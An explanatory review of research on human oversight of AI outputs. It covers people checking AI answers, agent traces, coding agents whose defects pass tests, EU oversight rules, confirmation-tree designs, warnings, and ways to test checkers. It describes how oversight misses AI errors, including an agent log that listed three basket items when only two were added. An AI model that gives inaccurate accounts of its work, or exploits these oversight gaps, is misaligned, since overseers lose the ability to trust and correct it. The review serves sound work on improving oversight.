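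A long answer contains many claims that a checker can confirm without learning whether the conclusion is right. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word. GPT-4's list of things to check included the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which appeared in both translations. Confirming that phrase would make the AI look competent but would not show which translation was better.

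Some increase in confidence can still be reasonable. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, all of which are true if the answer is right and exactly one of which is false if it is wrong. A checker who is 75% confident that the answer is right looks up five claims at random and finds them all true. This would happen half the time if the answer were wrong, so the checker's confidence should rise to about 86%.

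Over many wrong answers, however, a checker who always recognises a false claim would find it in half of them. Average confidence in these wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 43%, but in the experiment it rose. Participants may have failed to recognise the false claims when they looked them up, or given too much weight to the true ones. They may also have started out less confident in the AI than its record justified, so that some increase was warranted for both right and wrong answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a larger group who investigated the same claims without knowing which answer the AI had chosen.

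### Records of an agent's actions

When an agent finishes a task, the user can often inspect a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and stated reasons, sometimes with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, and all three concerned how to present the agent's process and answer, not a probability.

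In the first study, employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts. When ordering a pizza, they failed in only one of nine. In that attempt, the log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Rereading the log would not have revealed the error, just as recalculating a QRISK2 score from the pre-filled fields would have given the same wrong result.

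Participants also complained that the traces were long and repetitive. They wanted to do other work while the agent ran, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. A person who returns to a trace has to remember what they asked for and what the agent had already done, so checking it depends on memory as well as attention. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure memory, so the study cannot show how many errors people missed because they forgot something.

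The second study compared three shorter displays of a completed task. Participants caught the most errors with a display organised around the task's specification, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still carry out a step badly. One task in the first study was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website. In most failed attempts, the agent reached the appetiser section but did not scroll down to see the recipes in it. A summary saying the agent had "checked the appetiser section" would look fine. The trace would not list the recipes the agent never saw, so the checker would have to notice that something was missing.

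For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the existing display were (g = 0.85).

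With only 12 participants, all three estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on accuracy could be zero or a worthwhile improvement. Still, this interface would look like a success if judged by how confident users felt or how long they took, so relying on either measure to evaluate such interfaces could mislead.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check an agent's work without reading every line by running tests, which show whether the program gives the expected results. Passed tests can reassure a checker much as a high confidence score does, although they are not probabilities. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs are defective and the tests catch 60% of the defects. Out of 100 programs, 94 will pass, and four of those will be defective. Passing lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 4%, which justifies some reassurance. But the tests miss the four remaining defects,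 and running the same tests again will not find them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, and on others it had either a silent defect, which passed the automated checks, or a defect that made the checks visibly fail. Participants often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, but they readily identified the faulty code when the checks visibly failed.

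The researchers recorded participants' eye movements and on-screen actions as well as their results. Some participants who missed silent defects made only generic checks, which never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Others had such evidence in front of them but misread it.

Suppose a shop's program should give a discount on orders of £50 or more, but the agent has written it to give the discount only on orders above £50. Only an order of exactly £50 will reveal the error, so a checker who tries ten ordinary orders, such as £20 or £80, will see ten correct prices and miss it. To find it, the checker has to think about how the program could be wrong.

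The contrast between silent and visible defects shows how much people depended on an outside signal, but it does not measure attention alone. When a check fails, people already know there is a defect and only need to find the cause and repair it. The two kinds of defects may also have differed in difficulty. The experiment did not vary whether a probability was on the screen, so it cannot show whether "95% likely to be correct" would have made people less careful with the silent defects, or whether a low figure would have made them look more closely.

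Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less when time was short or the stakes were low, and one began to hand work over after seeing the AI do a good job. Sometimes an obvious failure made them careful again. One, who found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, said the experience "snapped me out of it".

The interviews could not show how long this renewed care lasts. In the model that Strickland and colleagues fitted to people's judgements of a ship-classification aid, one correct result could restore trust after two errors in a row. If people respond similarly to coding agents, a visible failure may help them catch the next silent defect only if that defect comes soon afterwards.

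Interviewees also said they could stay busy with an agent without examining its work. They approved its commands, answered "yes" or "no", and told it to fix whatever had failed, but paid attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. A record of these approvals would show that a person was involved at every stage, but not that anyone had looked for errors.

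## Rules and designs for human oversight

Requiring someone to check an automated output does not ensure that they notice mistakes, so Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system they use. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* summarises the article as requiring developers to design high-risk AI so that the person overseeing it can understand its strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The design must also enable this person to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and current laws do not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

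These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them a few days before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, and the delay allows time to put standards and support measures in place. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade body Leaseurope reports that the requirements will apply to high-risk AI embedded in other products from 2 August 2028.

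### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules of this kind assume an ability that people mostly lack. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight works, and when they discuss the evidence, they usually express doubts.

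Green thinks an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. A government agency might hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm make decisions alone, but feel free to use it once an employee has the final say. The employee then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it.

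The experiments on wrong estimates support much of this argument, but the Allegheny call workers are a partial exception. They had evidence beyond the displayed score. Whether oversight works therefore seems to depend on the conditions people work in.

Sterz and colleagues set out four such conditions, on the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
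- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk, and about which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that their mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access is the hardest condition for a checker to meet. It is also nearly circular, because a checker who knows an output is wrong has already detected the error. An employer can use the four conditions to decide what to look for, but only a test can show whether a particular screen and workload satisfy them. Green asks for the same kind of evidence, so the two positions differ mainly on what to do without it. Green would not allow the algorithm to be used, while Sterz and colleagues look for technical, personal and workplace factors that make the conditions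 easier to meet.

Some errors also cannot be caught by a person checking individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for problems across many outputs and can have the system redesigned. A GP who saw one plausible QRISK2 score had little reason to suspect a fault, but an analyst could have found it by comparing thousands of automatically filled scores with scores from hand-typed data.

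### Four ways to use the estimate

Organisations can also change what the checker sees. The table compares four basic designs.

| Design | How it could help catch errors | How errors could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the estimate | A low confidence score directs attention to a doubtful output | The checker anchors on a wrong figure or stops looking |
| Withhold the estimate | The checker's judgement stays independent | The checker loses useful information about which outputs to doubt |
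| Show it for some cases only | Unreliable estimates stay hidden | The filter misses some, or the checker misreads the gap |
| Collect human and AI judgements separately | A disagreement reveals that one of them is wrong | Both make the same mistake |

No known experiment has compared error detection rates across all four designs. The closest evidence on the third design comes from the clinicians who saw a notice in place of wrong scores. They still omitted more necessary treatments than they had without AI, so hiding an estimate does not always restore people's unaided judgement.

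Sterz and colleagues describe another selective design, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This makes the final decisions more accurate on some tasks, but a person limited to the set cannot correct the system when the right answer is missing.

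### A second person to settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* examines a design that keeps human and AI judgements separate, called the hybrid confirmation tree. It has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case and settles it.

The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets rather than with live participants. The datasets contained about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and the risk of re-arrest. For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people who had judged without AI advice. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice, which in some datasets included a probability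 or a confidence rating.

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of 4.45 points. But the whole advantage came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right.

| Accuracy of the tree compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| People without AI | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

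Each case had only two possible answers, so accuracy when the AI was wrong is the same as the detection rate. The tree therefore caught fewer of the AI's errors than people did with AI advice or with no AI. By these figures, the tree would raise about eight fewer false alarms per 100 cases than people with AI advice, but miss almost three more errors, so it would do more harm than good if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm.

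The difference comes from how each design resolves disagreements. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Cases that misled the AI seem to have misled many people too.

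The tree cannot catch a mistake that the first person and the AI share. Suppose the AI labels a malignant mole benign, and the first doctor independently does the same. Their answers match, so "benign" becomes the final diagnosis and no second doctor sees the mole.

Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, each person is right 70% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. The first person makes the same mistake as the AI in 60 of its 200 errors, and the tree accepts those immediately. The other 140 go to the second person, who sides with the AI in 42 and catches 98.

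| Out of 1,000 cases | First person alone | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, of 200 | 140 | 98 |
| Correct AI answers overturned, of 800 | 240 | 72 |
| Correct final answers | 700 | 826 |

The AI alone would get 800 cases right. The tree gets more right than either the AI or the first person alone, but it misses more than half of the AI's errors. Even a second person who never made a mistake could catch only 140 of the AI's 200 errors, because the other 60 would never reach them. An organisation could also send the second person a random tenth of the cases where the first person and the AI agree. In this example, that would be 62 cases, including about six that both got wrong, which is enough to show that such errors exist.

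The second person's ability still makes a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when a strong performer settled disagreements, but about one point worse when a weak performer did. Experts might therefore be most useful in the second position, where they see only the disputed cases, which made up 22% to 49% of the total depending on the dataset. A live trial could give different results, since an expert who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree may look more carefully than the people in these datasets did.

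### Choosing what to show and what to automate

An organisation could measure how people respond to the AI's estimates and calculate which design should work best, instead of testing every possible design. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a method for doing this when each case has two possible answers, such as true or false. The method depends on a single curve, V(x), the share of cases that people judge correctly when the screen shows a calibrated probability of x. Economists call such a measure a sufficient statistic because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think.

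For each x, the designer compares V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. A person should decide if people do better than that, and the AI should decide if they do worse. The table applies this rule to three points on the curve that the researchers estimated for fact-checking.

| AI's probability that a statement is true | People correct when they see it | Correct if the AI decides | More accurate choice |
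|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

The shape of the curve V(p), people's accuracy when they are given a probability p, determines what to show them in the cases left to them. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 40% in half of these cases and 60% in the rest. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of V(40%) and V(60%). If they know only that the average is 50%, their accuracy is V(50%). When the curve bends upwards like a bowl, the average of V(40%) and V(60%) is higher than V(50%), so it is better to show the exact figures. The curve could bend the other way if people stopped checking whenever the AI seemed sure, and then hiding some detail would be better.

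The method assumes that only the probability affects people's accuracy. A displayed 50% must have the same effect whether every case has a 50% probability or the cases are a mixture of 10% and 90% probabilities. The effect must also be the same whether the screen shows the probability in words or numbers.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 online participants in the United States to judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based database. Participants saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and could search the web. They were less accurate than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate in between. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

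People gave the AI's estimates too little influence mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Radiologists studied by two of the same researchers made a different mistake, giving too little weight to the AI's evidence.

In a second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs in random order. The table also shows the calculated accuracy of the AI alone.

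| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case, with one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide every case, with the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide every case, without an estimate | 68.9% |

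Showing people the AI's probability estimate raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points when they judged every statement, but made no significant difference when they judged only the statements the AI was unsure about. The estimates helped most in cases where the AI would have done better by itself.

The first-stage curve predicted the accuracy of all five designs to within 1.6 points. It was furthest off for people who saw no estimates. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easier for the AI were also easier for people, which slightly violates the method's assumption.

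The ranking could change if the goal were to catch errors. If the AI decides on 100 statements that it considers 81% likely to be true, it accepts all of them, including 19 false ones that nobody will check. People get 21 of the 100 wrong, which is slightly worse, but they may catch some of the false ones. Catching ten, for example, would mean missing nine and rejecting 12 true ones. An organisation that considers missed errors worse than false alarms could apply the same method to expected harm instead of accuracy, as long as harm also depends only on the displayed probability.

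The law may also rule out the most accurate design. Green notes that the EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a person has to decide every case, showing the estimate is the best option under the method.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also calculated how the best design would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The design would still leave some statements to people, but it would be hardly any more accurate than the AI alone. They ran no new experiment, so the result assumes that people would respond to each displayed probability as the participants did in 2024.

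### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

A warning is easier to introduce than a new workflow, but the evidence that warnings help is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified images of fictitious tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was always wrong about one type of image, which made up ten of the 60 images. The table gives the share of these ten images that participants misclassified while the AI was on. The figures for the second experiment combine two versions of the task.

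| Information given to the warned group | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 1: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second and found no significant benefit while the AI was on. Both groups with AI did far worse than people who worked alone.

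The warning may have had a delayed benefit in the third experiment. After the AI was switched off, warned participants misclassified 15% of the same type of image, compared with 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for people who had never had AI help. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected people.

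People can also know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still miss its errors. In the first experiment, the uninformed participants estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group came, but they followed its wrong suggestions most often.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) found that a stronger instruction did not help. They asked 131 people to sort geometric shapes into two categories or tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then recovered. Half of the participants read instructions to use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

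AI advice improved both groups' ability to tell the categories apart, by 0.85 units of d′ in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, so the overall harm from scepticism was very small. The sceptical group gained about 0.13 units less from correct advice. It may have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The results varied between the four versions of the experiment, and the sceptical group did better in one of them.

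The two studies made different comparisons. Peters and Scharlau told both groups that the AI might make errors and tested the effect of emphasising caution further, while the unwarned participants in the tissue experiments heard nothing about errors. The tasks also differed in difficulty. People could classify the tissue samples almost perfectly unaided, so anyone who became suspicious could look again and see the right answer. Peters and Scharlau's participants had an average d′ of 0.95 without AI, which corresponds to about 68% correct if they favoured neither category. Suspicion is less useful when people cannot tell whether it is justified. But difficulty cannot fully explain the different results, because the same warning worked in the second tissue experiment and not in the third.

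### Testing an organisation's own checkers

A bank or hospital cannot assume that its staff will respond to an estimate as online participants did, but it can test them with known errors. Closed cases with verified answers are the safest material because they avoid the ethical problem of giving staff wrong scores in live cases, which De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about child-abuse reports.

The test should include the kinds of error that matter in the job, such as wrong arithmetic, missing data and a method that does not apply. If the display includes a confidence score, the system's past mistakes are better test cases than invented ones because they come with the scores the system gave them. A tester who makes a correct answer wrong but leaves its score at 97% makes the scores look more misleading than they are.

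A computer should decide at random, for each case and checker, whether to show the estimate. Every checker then works both with and without estimates, and every case appears with the estimate to some checkers and without it to others. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the cases or the staff instead of the display. A third version, in which checkers judge each case before they see the estimate, would test whether cognitive forcing helps this group.

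To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, the test needs nearly 400 judgements of wrong outputs with each of the two displays. If 40 checkers share the work, each must judge about ten wrong outputs per display. If one output in ten is wrong, each checker must therefore review about 200 outputs across both displays. The test actually needs somewhat more judgements than this, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Planting more errors would shorten the test, but it could also make checkers more likely to object than they are in normal work.

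The organisation should then report detection and false-alarm rates separately for each display, and calculate d′ and the criterion from them. It should also separate errors with high confidence scores from errors with low ones.

To predict the effect on daily work, the organisation has to apply these rates to the usual share of wrong outputs, not the share in the test. Suppose displaying the estimate lowers the detection rate from 60% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, then for every 1,000 outputs, reviewers miss one more error and raise 99 fewer false alarms. If 10% are wrong, they miss ten more errors and raise 90 fewer false alarms.

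If the organisation also randomly assigned checkers to quiet or busy hours, the same test would show how workload changes the effect of the estimate.
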